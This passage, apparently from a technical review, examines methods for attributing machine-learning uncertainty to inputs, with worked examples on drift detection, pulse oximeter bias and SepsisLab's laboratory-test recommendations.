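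Using an average patient as the reference also gives a different result from averaging over patients. Suppose half the ward has no fever and half has a fever of 2 degrees. The average fever is 1 degree, which would add 1 to the variance. But a fever of 2 degrees adds 4 and no fever adds nothing, so the ward's fevers add 2 on average. The patient's fever, which adds 9, therefore contributes 8 relative to the average patient and 7 relative to the average over patients.

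Neither answer is wrong, because changing the reference changes the question. Software causes a problem when it chooses the reference without telling the user. Sarpong and Commey list several common choices, including all inputs set to zero, the population average and a random sample of the training data. They argue that attributions have meaning only relative to such choices and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

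### Questions that a share cannot answer

A patient takes 50 mg of a drug, and the model gives a variance of 8. At the reference dose of 100 mg, the variance would be 5, so the dose gets a share of 3. A doctor can't conclude from this share that a slightly higher dose would make the outcome more predictable. It would if the variance fell steadily between the two doses, to 7.4 at 60 mg. But another model could give the dose the same share of 3 and have a variance that rises to 12 at 60 mg before falling to 5 by 100 mg.

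*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an attribution method is complete and linear, no rule that uses its attributions to infer how the model behaves near a case can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. A complete method's shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. With a linear method, if a model is a sum of separate effects, one per input, each input's share depends only on its own effect. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

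The theorem assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood in question and that the model is flexible enough to change its output there. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough. The proof keeps the model fixed near the patient and changes it elsewhere to give the share any desired value. The theorem is about outputs in general, so it should also cover a network's variance output, at least when the network outputs the logarithm of the variance, which doesn't have to be positive.

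Shapley values satisfy both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues misread this result when they describe it as proof that the two properties can't coexist. The theorem instead limits how people can use the shares.

The theorem describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave better, using five tabular and three image datasets with ten networks for each. They checked how well attributions showed whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether small changes to an input mattered at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as its slope, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of all zeros was generally worse than one with every input at its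 minimum, which a user could not have known in advance.

The other reply is that many uses of uncertainty attribution don't depend on local behaviour. The theorem affects the inference that a small change in dose would help, but a share of 3 still correctly describes part of the difference between this patient's variance and the reference patient's.

Developers can answer such questions directly by changing the input and running the model again, though the answer describes the model rather than the patient. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many runs this takes. Suppose a 5% change in an input never changes the output by more than 5%, and the developers want to detect an effect of 1%. For one input, testing five randomly chosen values would detect it at least 92% of the time. For ten inputs varied together, they would need roughly 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90%.

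### Separating noise from disagreement

Attributing noise and unfamiliarity separately helps people decide whether to be cautious or collect more training data, but only if the model separates the two. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that image classifiers mostly don't. They tested 12 methods that estimate both kinds of uncertainty from one set of predictions, using the entropy formula described at the start. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.78 for every method and as high as 0.99. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

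Some correlation between uncertainty from noisy labels and uncertainty from inexperience is unavoidable, because ambiguous images have noisier labels and are also rarer in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and a measure of how far an image was from the training data. But developers who used this pair would need examples of unfamiliar images. The distance measure had been trained on the same kind of corrupted images that it later had to detect, and its advantage vanished when the corruption was more severe.

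The problem also appears outside image classification. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the researchers deliberately used different methods for the two kinds of uncertainty, but the estimates were still highly correlated for most models, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for one. If both estimates are high for the same forecasts, a fire service can't tell whether to collect more data or accept that those days are hard to predict.

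*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) argues that correlation between the estimates isn't by itself evidence of failure, because a well-calibrated model should produce correlated estimates when the two kinds of uncertainty occur together. It argues for testing instead whether each estimate is independent of the other kind of uncertainty. Models can fail this test too. In one of the paper's comparisons, the epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with aleatoric uncertainty for a pretrained network but only 0.312 for a network trained from scratch. Mucsányi and colleagues also found correlations well above the unavoidable correlation they measured.

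Better training may make estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty less correlated. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes models that use separate parameters for each. One set learns to predict avoidable errors and the other learns how ambiguous each label is. This substantially reduced the correlation on five benchmarks without harming the predictions. However, the ambiguity labels came from sources such as disagreement between annotators. A hospital could collect such labels for a scan by asking several doctors to read it, but not for length of stay, because each admission has only one.

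All these studies rely on indirect evidence because real datasets don't include the true epistemic uncertainty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), Wizgall, Tirpitz, Mucsányi and colleagues created 13 datasets with real inputs and simulated outcomes. They knew how the outcomes were generated, so they could calculate which underlying functions remained plausible given the training data. For squared error, they define epistemic uncertainty as the variance of those functions' predictions plus the squared distance between the average of those predictions and the model's prediction.

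Suppose the plausible functions, all equally likely, predict stays of 8, 10 and 12 days, and the model predicts 13. The variance of the plausible predictions is 2.67 and the squared distance from their mean to the model's prediction is 9, so the epistemic uncertainty is 11.67. An ensemble whose members all predict 13 days would give an uncertainty of zero. Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods and found that most followed the variance more closely than the total epistemic uncertainty, so those methods missed the model's bias. An attribution of ensemble disagreement can't show which input causes an error that all the members share.

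### Errors that look like noise

The bias that ensembles miss often reappears as noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, split the squared error that a network's variance output learns into two parts:

learned variance = true noise variance + (systematic error)²

They demonstrated this with simulated data that, in one region, had almost no noise but followed a curve that was hard to learn. A deep ensemble failed to fit the curve there and reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the truth. They also point out that ensemble members trained on the same data differ only in their random starts and other training details, so their disagreement doesn't show how much the predictions would change with a different sample of patients.

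Jiménez and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty cannot be fully estimated, because no method has access to the true process. Developers can still find some systematic errors by training a better model, as with the robot arm data. But if nobody finds a better model, the remaining error may be noise, or it may be a systematic error that everyone has missed.

Errors in the inputs can be impossible to distinguish from errors in the model. Suppose a hospital predicts length of stay by tripling the reading from a quick blood test, and the squared errors average 25. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1 around the readings, the test accounts for 9 of the 25, and influences that the model leaves out account for the other 16. If the standard deviation is 5/3, the test accounts for all 25 and the model leaves nothing out. When both kinds of error follow bell curves and don't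 depend on the reading, the two explanations produce the same pattern of readings and outcomes, so neither more records of the same kind nor a better attribution method could show which is right. Flood forecasters face the same difficulty when a river rises higher than predicted, because either the rain gauges or the model of how rain reaches the river could be wrong.

The hospital needs information from outside these records. It could send some of the blood samples to a precise laboratory and measure how far the quick readings are from the true values. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1, even a perfect blood test would lower the average squared error only from 25 to 16. Reducing it further would require a better model or additional inputs.

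## Auditing: finding shifted inputs, faulty sensors and hidden bias

Auditors of a model in use look for inputs that have changed since training, sensors that have failed and groups of people for whom the predictions are wrong. The third premise is that they do this better when they know which inputs the uncertainty comes from. Four studies bear on that claim, but none involved auditors. The researchers created a fault or a gap in the data and checked which inputs the uncertainty came from, so they already knew what they were looking for.

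### A model trained only on women

Sarawgi and colleagues tested the deep split ensemble on recordings of 156 people, some with Alzheimer's dementia, describing the same picture. They trained the model on 108 of these people to predict each person's score on a 30-point test of cognition, and tested it on the other 48. The inputs formed three clusters. The disfluency cluster held 11 measures, including the rates of nine kinds of pause. The intervention cluster recorded the order in which the subject and the interviewer spoke. The acoustic cluster held 21 values condensed from 6,373 measurements of the sound.

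The deep split ensemble had an RMSE of 4.37 points, compared with 4.90 for a deep ensemble. With 48 test subjects, each figure has a standard error of roughly 10%, or nearly half a point, so the difference is only suggestive. The clusters' NLLs were 2.94, 2.98 and 2.94. A constant variance matched to the test errors would have scored slightly better, at 2.89. Using the test errors gives the constant an advantage, but the comparison still gives little sign that the three variances identified the people whose scores the model would get wrong.

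Sarawgi and colleagues trained models on the women in the dataset and tested them on the men. They expected voices to differ between the sexes, but not pauses or interventions. The deep ensemble's single entropy rose for the men. In the deep split ensemble, only the acoustic cluster's entropy rose markedly, and they interpret this rise as a hidden gender bias in the acoustic data.

The evidence is a density plot (a smoothed histogram) of the entropies from a small sample. A fair comparison also requires data from women who were not in the training set, because a model's predictions tend to be more certain for cases it was trained on.

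Higher entropy does not prove that predictions are biased. If the model's scores for men were 3 points too low on average but its variance output stayed at 16, the predictions would be biased and the entropy would not change. If the variance output rose from 16 to 36 while the predictions stayed right on average, the entropy would rise by 0.41 nats without any bias. The dataset includes the men's real scores, so Sarawgi and colleagues could have checked for bias by calculating the average error for men, but they don't report that error.

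An auditor could still take the result as a reason to test the model on men's voices, though comparing the pitch of the new and training recordings would probably have given the same reason to do so.

### Added noise and missing hats

Watson and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on 80% of the cases in each of four public datasets (breast cancer, diabetes, radar signals and sonar signals). They then added a little random noise to one randomly chosen input in the other 20%. Their entropy game gave the noisy input large shares of the uncertainty. This was a harder test than the earlier one by Sarawgi and colleagues, because the noisy values rarely fell outside the training range.

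Watson and colleagues present the results only as plots. They don't count how often an undisturbed input ranked higher, so the method's error rate is unknown.

Some noisy inputs had large negative shares, meaning that the disturbed value lowered the model's uncertainty. For example, if noise in a blood test moves a patient's predicted risk from 50% to 90%, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, even though the noise has made the test less informative. An auditor who looks only for inputs that raise uncertainty would miss such cases.

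Bley and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks to classify faces as male or female, using a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. They left every image with a hat out of one ensemble's training data, and every image with eyeglasses out of another's. They then continued training a copy of each ensemble on the omitted images. Accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats and from 97.9% to 98.2% for eyeglasses. On their 30,000 test images, each gain amounts to about 90 fewer mistakes, a reduction of roughly one in seven.

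To find the source of the uncertainty, they attributed the networks' disagreement to individual pixels, using the diagonal version of their covariance method. The test images came with outlines of visual features such as hats, so they could add up the attributions within each outline. Before the extra training, the missing item was a primary source of disagreement. Its contribution fell afterwards, which accounted for most of the reduction in uncertainty.

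The choice of images favoured the method. For each item, Bley and colleagues examined the 100 images whose uncertainty had fallen most after the extra training. An auditor looking for a gap in the data could not choose images this way, because they would not yet have the retrained model.

The researchers also didn't use the attributions to decide what data to add. They added photographs with hats because they had earlier removed them. They didn't compare the gain with the gain from adding the same number of other photographs, or photographs that someone chose without seeing the attributions. The experiment shows that the method can locate a known gap, but not that it leads to better data collection.

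### Which sensor a spacecraft model relies on

A spacecraft can measure its rotation with a gyroscope, but the gyroscope's error builds up over time. It can also use star trackers, which are cameras that determine its orientation from the stars. Star trackers don't drift, but their readings are noisier and less frequent. In *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to correct the gyroscope. The network receives one second of readings from the gyroscope and two star trackers, and outputs a correction and a variance for each of the three axes of rotation.

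The data came from 100 simulated runs of about 3.2 hours each. Without correction, the orientation calculated from the gyroscope alone was about 29 degrees off by the end of a run. The network reduced the average error in the rotation rate by 91% compared with the raw readings, and by 82% compared with subtracting the average bias.

The researchers then degraded the sensors at three levels of severity. They added noise to both types of sensor, gave the gyroscope extra bias and drift, and froze the star trackers' readings for up to 15 seconds. Integrated Gradients attributed both the correction and its predicted variance almost entirely to the gyroscope, especially its y-axis. The star trackers' shares were negligible at every level.

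This stability makes the attributions less useful for finding a fault. The star trackers were also faulty, yet their shares hardly changed. The three levels appear to have combined faults in both types of sensor, so there is no correct answer to compare the shares with. Degrading one type of sensor at a time would show whether the attributions can distinguish a faulty gyroscope from a faulty star tracker.

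De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues warn that the attributions show what the model relies on, not physical causes. A network can rely mainly on one of two related inputs, as in the earlier example of a duplicated blood test, and the gyroscope and star trackers measure the same rotation. The researchers still suggest that future monitoring systems could use such explanations to identify the sensors responsible for a rise in uncertainty, but their results give little support for this.

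The predicted variance was also a poor guide to how much harm the faults did, because it rose with their severity but became too large relative to the actual errors. Disagreement between the five networks in an ensemble separated normal from degraded conditions more clearly. However, De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues attributed only the predicted variance to sensors and left attributing the disagreement to future work. They write both that training excluded the degraded data and that they retrained the ensembles with it, so it is unclear whether the faults were new to the networks.

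Even a correct attribution of uncertainty to one sensor would not show that the sensor is faulty. If the reading from a tank's level gauge slowly rises, the tank may be filling or the gauge may be drifting. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) tests a diagnostic method on this problem. With a single channel of data, the method attributed only 2 of 207 sensor drifts to the instrument. Adding a second channel raised the proportion of correct diagnoses across all fault types from 91.2% to 99.0%. These figures come from synthetic data, and the method did less well on some recorded signals. An uncertainty attribution has the same limitation as a single channel, because it identifies an input without showing whether the reading is accurate.

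### Simpler ways to find a shifted input

An auditor can find a shifted input without estimating uncertainty. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) test compares an input's values in the training data with its values in use. For every threshold, it calculates the proportion of values below the threshold in each set, and the K–S statistic is the largest difference between the two proportions. If 20% of the training patients were over 80 but 50% of the new patients are, the statistic for age is at least 0.30. The test would almost certainly have found the input to which Sarawgi and colleagues added extreme noise, and probably the difference between women's and men's voices. It might have missed the milder noise that Watson and colleagues used, but they did not try the test.

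Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can attribute the model's actual errors to its inputs. Watson and colleagues describe LossSHAP, which divides the loss on each case among the inputs. This is more direct than uncertainty attribution, which explains only the predicted size of the errors.

The main argument for uncertainty attribution here is that drift tests give too many warnings and outcomes can arrive too late. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (Mougan and Nielsen, 2022) gives the example of a column of random numbers. If its distribution shifts, a drift test raises an alarm even though the predictions are as good as before. Large samples make this worse. With 10,000 training cases and 10,000 new ones, a K–S statistic of only 0.02 is statistically significant at the 5% level. Uncertainty attribution gives little or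 no weight to a shift that doesn't affect the uncertainty, and it doesn't need outcomes. Watson and colleagues mention online advertising, where someone may buy a product a week after seeing an advertisement. For a model that predicts cancer recurrence, the wait could be years.

But a shift can make predictions less accurate without changing the predicted uncertainty. In the earlier X–Z example, the outcome has mean X and variance Z². Suppose the sensor for X starts reading 0.3 too high. Every prediction is then 0.3 too high, and the mean squared error rises from 0.33 to 0.42. A model that has learned the variance correctly still outputs Z², so X's share of the uncertainty remains zero. An ensemble might disagree about readings above 1, which never occurred in training, but 70% of the readings would still fall within the training range. The K–S statistic for X would be 0.3, so a drift test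 would detect the fault easily.

To learn which shifts affect the predictions, an auditor can monitor ordinary feature attributions over time, as proposed in earlier work that Mougan and Nielsen cite. This monitoring requires neither outcomes nor an uncertainty estimate, so a lack of outcomes is not by itself a reason to prefer uncertainty attribution.

Mougan and Nielsen compared uncertainty attribution with drift tests directly. They sorted each dataset by one input, trained a model on the middle third and applied it to the whole dataset. This created a gradual shift for which they already had the outcomes. The width of their prediction intervals followed the model's squared error more closely than classical drift statistics did. One likely reason is that the K–S statistic reaches its maximum of 1 once all the new values lie above the training range, while the model's error can keep growing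 as those values move further away.

Their intervals combine the typical error, which is the same for every case, with the disagreement between models fitted to resampled data, which varies. The Shapley values they use to explain the width can therefore reflect how unfamiliar a case is, but not differences in noise between cases.

There is weaker evidence that these shares locate the source of a problem better than drift tests do. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which presents the same work, describes this advantage as shown only "qualitatively". It also notes that detecting a decline in performance without outcome data may be impossible if nobody can characterise the shift. The comparison better supports using uncertainty to monitor a model than using attributions to diagnose one.

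Drift tests can also miss serious problems. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually changed one causal relationship in simulated data. The classifier's precision, the proportion of its positive predictions that were correct, fell substantially, but neither the K–S test nor another test of single inputs detected a change in the variable concerned.

Uncertainty attribution might detect such a change if individual inputs keep their usual distributions but occur in new combinations. An ensemble may disagree about those combinations, and an attribution could then reveal a problem that the K–S test misses. If only the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, the uncertainty figures and their attributions stay the same, because a trained model calculates its uncertainty from the inputs alone, and the change can be found only by checking new outcomes.

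An auditor should therefore start with drift tests, which take little compute, and then use attributions to help decide which shifted inputs to investigate first. The auditor should not ignore a shifted input just because its share of the uncertainty is low.

### A sensor that is always wrong in the same way

All the faults so far involve a difference between training and use, but a sensor can also give the same wrong readings in both. A pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin, tends to overestimate saturation in people with darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, a 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues, brought the problem wide attention. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a later laboratory study, quotes its finding that Black patients had "nearly three times the frequency" of low oxygen that the oximeter missed,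 compared with White patients. The later study criticises the earlier one for pooling devices from different manufacturers.

In *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples in American veterans' hospitals. They counted cases of occult hypoxaemia, in which the oximeter shows at least 92% but the true saturation is below 88%. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports a similar comparison in 1,061 children. The table gives the average overestimate and its standard deviation in percentage points of saturation.

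| Patients | Average overestimate | Standard deviation | Occult hypoxaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans, White | 2.3 | 6.6 | 15.6% |
| Veterans, Black | 4.0 | 7.3 | 19.6% |
| Children, White | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8% |
| Children, Black | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.6% |

Among the children, the average overestimate differed by race but the standard deviation did not, so comparing variances would have shown no difference between the groups. Among the veterans, the variance was also about 22% higher for Black patients, so real sensors can differ between groups in both average error and variance. Both studies used race as a stand-in for skin colour and included only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood sample. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that occult hypoxaemia is probably more common among Black patients, but that the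 evidence on how it affects their health is insufficient.

A simplified example shows how a model can learn from such readings without becoming more uncertain. Suppose a patient's expected hospital stay in days is 100 minus the true saturation, with a noise variance of 4. The oximeter always reads 2 points too high for 90% of patients and 4 points too high for the other 10%, who have darker skin. These proportions are the same at every reading, and skin colour is not one of the model's inputs.

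At a reading of 96, the true saturation is 94 for the first group and 92 for the second, so their expected stays are 6 and 8 days. The best single prediction is the average across all patients, 6.2 days, which is 0.2 days too long for the first group and 1.8 days too short for the second. Mixing the two groups raises the variance only from 4 to 4.36.

None of the usual warnings would identify the oximeter:

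- The variance is 4.36 at every reading, so the oximeter's share of the variance output is zero.
- Every member of a well-trained ensemble predicts 6.2 days, so there is no disagreement to attribute.
- The readings have the same distribution in training and in use, so a drift test finds no shift.
- The formula for propagated error uses the standard deviation of the sensor's error, which a constant bias does not change.

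Adding skin colour to the inputs would let the model predict 6 and 8 days correctly. Doctors can make a similar adjustment by hand. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites a study in which target readings of 92% for White patients and 95% for Black patients reliably predicted satisfactory oxygen levels. If skin colour is not an input, an auditor could still find the bias by calculating the average error for each group, provided the hospital records skin colour.

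Even that check fails if the outcome depends on the faulty reading. Suppose the model predicts whether staff will give a patient extra oxygen, and they do so whenever the oximeter shows less than 92%. The model can then predict their decisions with no uncertainty and no errors in either group. A patient whose true saturation is 88% but whose oximeter shows 92% gets no extra oxygen, as the model predicted, so the prediction counts as correct. Attributing the model's errors to its inputs would not reveal the faulty readings, because the model makes no errors.

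The auditor needs a measurement from a source other than the oximeter, such as an arterial blood sample, for enough patients in each group. A single accurate reading may not be enough to show that the device is reliable for a particular patient. Valbuena and colleagues studied patients whose first oximeter reading closely matched a blood sample and who had a reading of 92% later the same day. The estimated chance of occult hypoxaemia at the later reading was 2.7% for White patients and 12.9% for Black patients, although the estimate for Black patients is very uncertain.

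Regulators have started to ask manufacturers for better evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first warned about the accuracy of pulse oximeters in 2021, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a non-binding draft, recommends how manufacturers should test and label them, partly because skin pigmentation can affect accuracy. The FDA expects some oximeters already on sale to meet the new criteria without significant changes to their hardware or software.

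The FDA advised manufacturers in 2013 to test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but a recommendation alone may not produce these data. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears a device for sale. Only 25% of those for oximeters since 2016 contained any of 17 search terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, so an auditor often cannot learn from the summaries whether the manufacturer tested an oximeter on patients like the hospital's own.

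## Choosing the next measurement

When a prediction is uncertain because an input is missing, someone can often obtain it. Software can estimate how much each missing measurement would reduce the uncertainty and recommend the one that would reduce it most. This estimate uses the information meaning of "drives" and is made before anyone knows the measurement's result.

Watson and colleagues list acquiring missing values as one use of their entropy shares, but a Shapley value isn't quite the right figure for this because it averages over the orders in which results might arrive, while a doctor chooses a test with one particular set of results available. In the earlier example with a share of −5.5, the test would lower the variance by 4 if the other result were missing and by 7 if it were already on file.

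### How SepsisLab ranks laboratory tests

Sepsis is organ failure in response to an infection, and it can kill within hours. A blood culture, the standard test, takes at least eight hours, so doctors have to decide before they have the result. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* reports interviews with five doctors and a nurse at one hospital about the sepsis alert in Epic, their electronic record system. One emergency doctor said that relying on the alert would delay the department's diagnoses by three to four hours. Most of the six ignored the alert's score because it didn't show what to do next.

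The researchers then built SepsisLab, which estimates the risk of sepsis over the next four hours and recommends laboratory tests. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate a mean and a standard deviation for each missing result from the data on file.
2. Draw many sets of plausible results and compute the risk from each set. The standard deviation of these risks is the uncertainty, U.
3. For each candidate test i, simulate 500 possible results. For each one, draw the other missing results again and compute the standard deviation of the risks. The average over the 500 is Uᵢ.
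4. Rank the tests by the expected reduction, U − Uᵢ, and display the top five.

Suppose a patient's risk is 15% and two results are missing, lactate and an infection marker. Lactate is equally likely to be high, which would raise the risk by 4 percentage points, or normal, which would lower it by 4. The marker has a one in ten chance of being clear, which would lower the risk by 9 points; otherwise the risk would rise by 1. If the results are independent, their variances of 16 and 9 add up to 25, so U, the standard deviation, is 5 points. Measuring lactate would reduce U by 2 points, to 3, and measuring the marker would reduce it by 1, to 4, so SepsisLab would rank lactate first.

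U measures how precisely the model can estimate the risk, not how predictable the outcome is. With both results on file, U would be zero, but a patient whose risk turned out to be 12% might or might not develop sepsis.

Simulating every test takes many runs of the model. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SepsisLab*, the companion technical paper, replace the simulation with the formula for propagated error, using the standard deviation of each missing result in place of a measurement error:

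reduction from test i = (∂f/∂xᵢ)² σᵢ² + Σⱼ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂f/∂xⱼ) ρᵢⱼ σᵢσⱼ

The sum runs over the other missing tests, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between two results. The formula is accurate only if the risk changes nearly linearly across the plausible results, so the researchers added a training penalty for departures from linearity within two standard deviations. They claim that this limits the approximation error with a probability above 95%. That holds for one missing result, but ten independent missing results all lie within two standard deviations only about 63% of the time.

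The formula can also undervalue a test whose result helps predict another missing result. Suppose the model uses test A but not test B, and the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.9. Without A's result, the risk has a standard deviation of 10 points. The slope for B is zero, so the formula assigns B no reduction in variance. But knowing B's result would lower the variance from 100 to 19, because it reveals most of A's. If A takes eight hours and B takes one, B may be the better test to order. The simulation would account for this if it redraws A's value to fit each simulated result for B.

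The standard deviations themselves may be wrong. Yin and colleagues give the loss for learning them as (error)²/2σ² + σ²/2, where the usual Gaussian loss has log σ² in place of σ² in the second term. The printed loss is lowest when σ² equals the square root of the average squared error, rather than the average squared error itself. On a standardised scale, the model would assign a variance of 0.5 to a result it can estimate with an error variance of 0.25. The formula may be a misprint. If it isn't, tests with fairly predictable results look more worth ordering than they are.

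### Results from a tenth of the tests

The case study tested the recommendations on MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. It measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.79 with every laboratory result deleted, as for a patient who has just arrived, 0.89 with the 9.6% of results that the algorithm selected, and 0.90 with all the results. Three simpler models also recovered most of the difference between having no results and having all of them. But the researchers didn't compare the selected results with a random 9.6%, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the algorithm's choices rather than from having more results.

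Yin and colleagues do make that comparison on MIMIC-III and records from Amsterdam and Ohio State University. The table lists their AUCs. "Straight-line training" means training with the penalty described above.

| Results available | Choice of tests | MIMIC-III | Amsterdam | Ohio State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Random | 0.785 | 0.793 | 0.811 |
| 8% | Simulation | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.886 |
| 8% | Formula, ordinary training | 0.810 | 0.814 | 0.881 |
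| 8% | Formula, straight-line training | 0.835 | 0.840 | 0.929 |
| All recorded | None needed, ordinary training | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.903 |
| All recorded | None needed, straight-line training | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.934 |

Choosing tests by expected reduction in uncertainty clearly beat choosing at random, and the formula did about as well as the simulation. Most of the full method's further lead did not come from better choices. On MIMIC-III, straight-line training raised the AUC by 0.025 when the algorithm chose the tests, and by 0.017 when every recorded result was available and there was nothing to choose. On the Amsterdam data, the gain was larger when every result was available. The penalty seems to have produced a better model of sepsis, whichever tests the doctors order.

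These experiments used old records, where missing results are hard to avoid. About 65% of the values in the MIMIC-III data are missing. When the algorithm selected a test that nobody had done, Yin and colleagues used an estimate from the patient's other data as the result. An estimate adds no information, so the AUCs may understate what a real test would have contributed. The reported fall in uncertainty may be overstated, because software that treats the estimate as a measured value will report a narrower range anyway. The real results mostly come from patients whose doctors had a reason to order the test, so they are weak evidence about what it would find in patients whose doctors saw no need for it.

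Yin and colleagues also found that missing values were the largest source of uncertainty in roughly the first 15 hours after admission. After that, more of the uncertainty came from the model, and another laboratory test could reduce the uncertainty less.

### What the clinicians said

The same six clinicians each tried a prototype of SepsisLab for about half an hour, using ten cases from MIMIC-III, half of them with sepsis. They could select one or more missing tests and see how much the range around the predicted risk was expected to narrow. All six liked the recommendations and said they would use them. One said, "I will order those labs. It's not a problem". Another warned against showing too much information at once, and some were unsure how reliable such a complex model would be. The researchers caution that all six came from a single hospital and that the prototype wasn't connected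 to its record system.

This is an encouraging sign that doctors would follow the recommendations, but it isn't evidence that the tests are worth ordering. Nobody in the sessions had to wait for a result, pay for it or take blood from a patient. Doctors who agree this easily could also order unnecessary tests.

The display also shouldn't imply that a test is expected to raise the risk. One clinician described it as showing a score of 5 that would become 15 with the suggested result. A particular result could have that effect, but if the possible results would raise the risk on average, a consistent model's current estimate should already be higher. Before the test, the only expected change should be a narrower range.

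Yin and colleagues describe a version of SepsisLab in the Epic system at Ohio State's medical centre, with hourly updates. They were recruiting clinicians to measure its effect on patients and how satisfied users were with it, but the paper has no results from that evaluation.

### Less uncertainty or a better decision

A test can greatly reduce uncertainty without changing what anyone does. Suppose doctors treat for sepsis when the risk is above 10%. One patient has a risk of 30%, which a missing test result would move to 20% or 40%. Another has a risk of 11%, which the missing result would move to 7% or 15%. The test would reduce uncertainty more for the first patient, but doctors will treat that patient whatever it shows. For the second patient, a result that lowers the risk to 7% would lead them not to treat.

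The threshold lets us quantify this. Treating patients whose risk is 10% or higher implies that treatment does nine times as much good for a patient with sepsis as it does harm to a patient without it. If the harm is 1 unit and the good is 9, treating a patient at risk p has an average net benefit of 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1 units.

At 11%, treating without the test is worth 0.1 units. The test would change the 11% to either 15% or 7%, with equal probability. The doctors would treat at 15%, which is worth 0.5 units, and not treat at 7%, which is worth 0. The average is 0.25, so the test adds 0.15 units. At 30%, treatment is worth 2 units on average with or without the test, so the test adds nothing.

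The gain at 11% is a net figure. Among 200 such patients, using the test would mean that 93 people avoid an unnecessary treatment and 7 people with sepsis go untreated. That avoids 93 units of harm and gives up 63 units of good, for a net gain of 30 units, or 0.15 per patient.

The general rule is known as the value of information:

value of a test = Σᵣ P(r) maxₐ B(a, r) − maxₐ Σᵣ P(r) B(a, r)

Here P(r) is the probability of result r, and B(a, r) is the expected benefit of action a for a patient with that result. In the first term the doctor chooses after seeing the result, and in the second the doctor chooses now. The test's net value is this value minus the cost of the test, any harm from doing it and the loss from waiting for it, all in the same units. The doctor should order the test with the highest net value, or act without further tests if none has a positive net value.

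Yin and colleagues cite research suggesting that diagnosing sepsis an hour earlier may improve the chance of survival by 4%, and most laboratory results at Ohio State are back within an hour. At 11%, the test is still worthwhile unless a patient with sepsis loses more than 2 of the 9 units while waiting for the result. At 30%, any delay is a loss with no offsetting benefit. Doctors can avoid much of this loss by starting treatment immediately and stopping it if the result is reassuring.

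The answer also depends on which actions the calculation includes. For a patient with a 30% risk, a result that can't change whether to treat might still determine which antibiotic to use or whether to book an intensive care bed. Calibration matters too. If 12% of patients with a stated risk of 7% develop sepsis, the test will lead doctors to withhold treatment they should give.

SepsisLab's ranking doesn't account for whether a measurement could change the treatment decision. For the patient at 15% risk, it puts lactate first, but measuring lactate is worth nothing because it would move the risk to 11% or 19%, and the doctors would treat either way. The infection marker has a one in ten chance of lowering the risk to 6%, at which they would not treat, so measuring it has a small value of 0.04 units.

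SepsisLab's rule for when to prompt has a similar weakness. It recommends more tests when the entropy of the current risk is above 0.25, and that entropy depends only on the risk, not on what is missing. Suppose a patient's risk is 3%, and a missing test has a one in ten chance of raising it to 21% and otherwise lowers it to 1%. The entropy is 0.13 nats (0.19 bits), so SepsisLab does not prompt, although the test is worth 0.11 units. SepsisLab does prompt for the patient at 30%, whose entropy is 0.61 nats.

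Developers could correct much of this with little work. The simulation already calculates the risk after each possible result, so the software would only have to record how often that risk crosses the treatment threshold, and by how much. The hospital would have to supply the data on costs, harms and delays.

### The smoker

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* lists choosing tests as one purpose of explaining uncertainty. In its lung cancer example, "smoker: yes" was assigned the largest contribution, but the oncologist drew on medical knowledge to ask how much the man smokes. egRUE's reconstruction-based score does not estimate what a more detailed answer would add.

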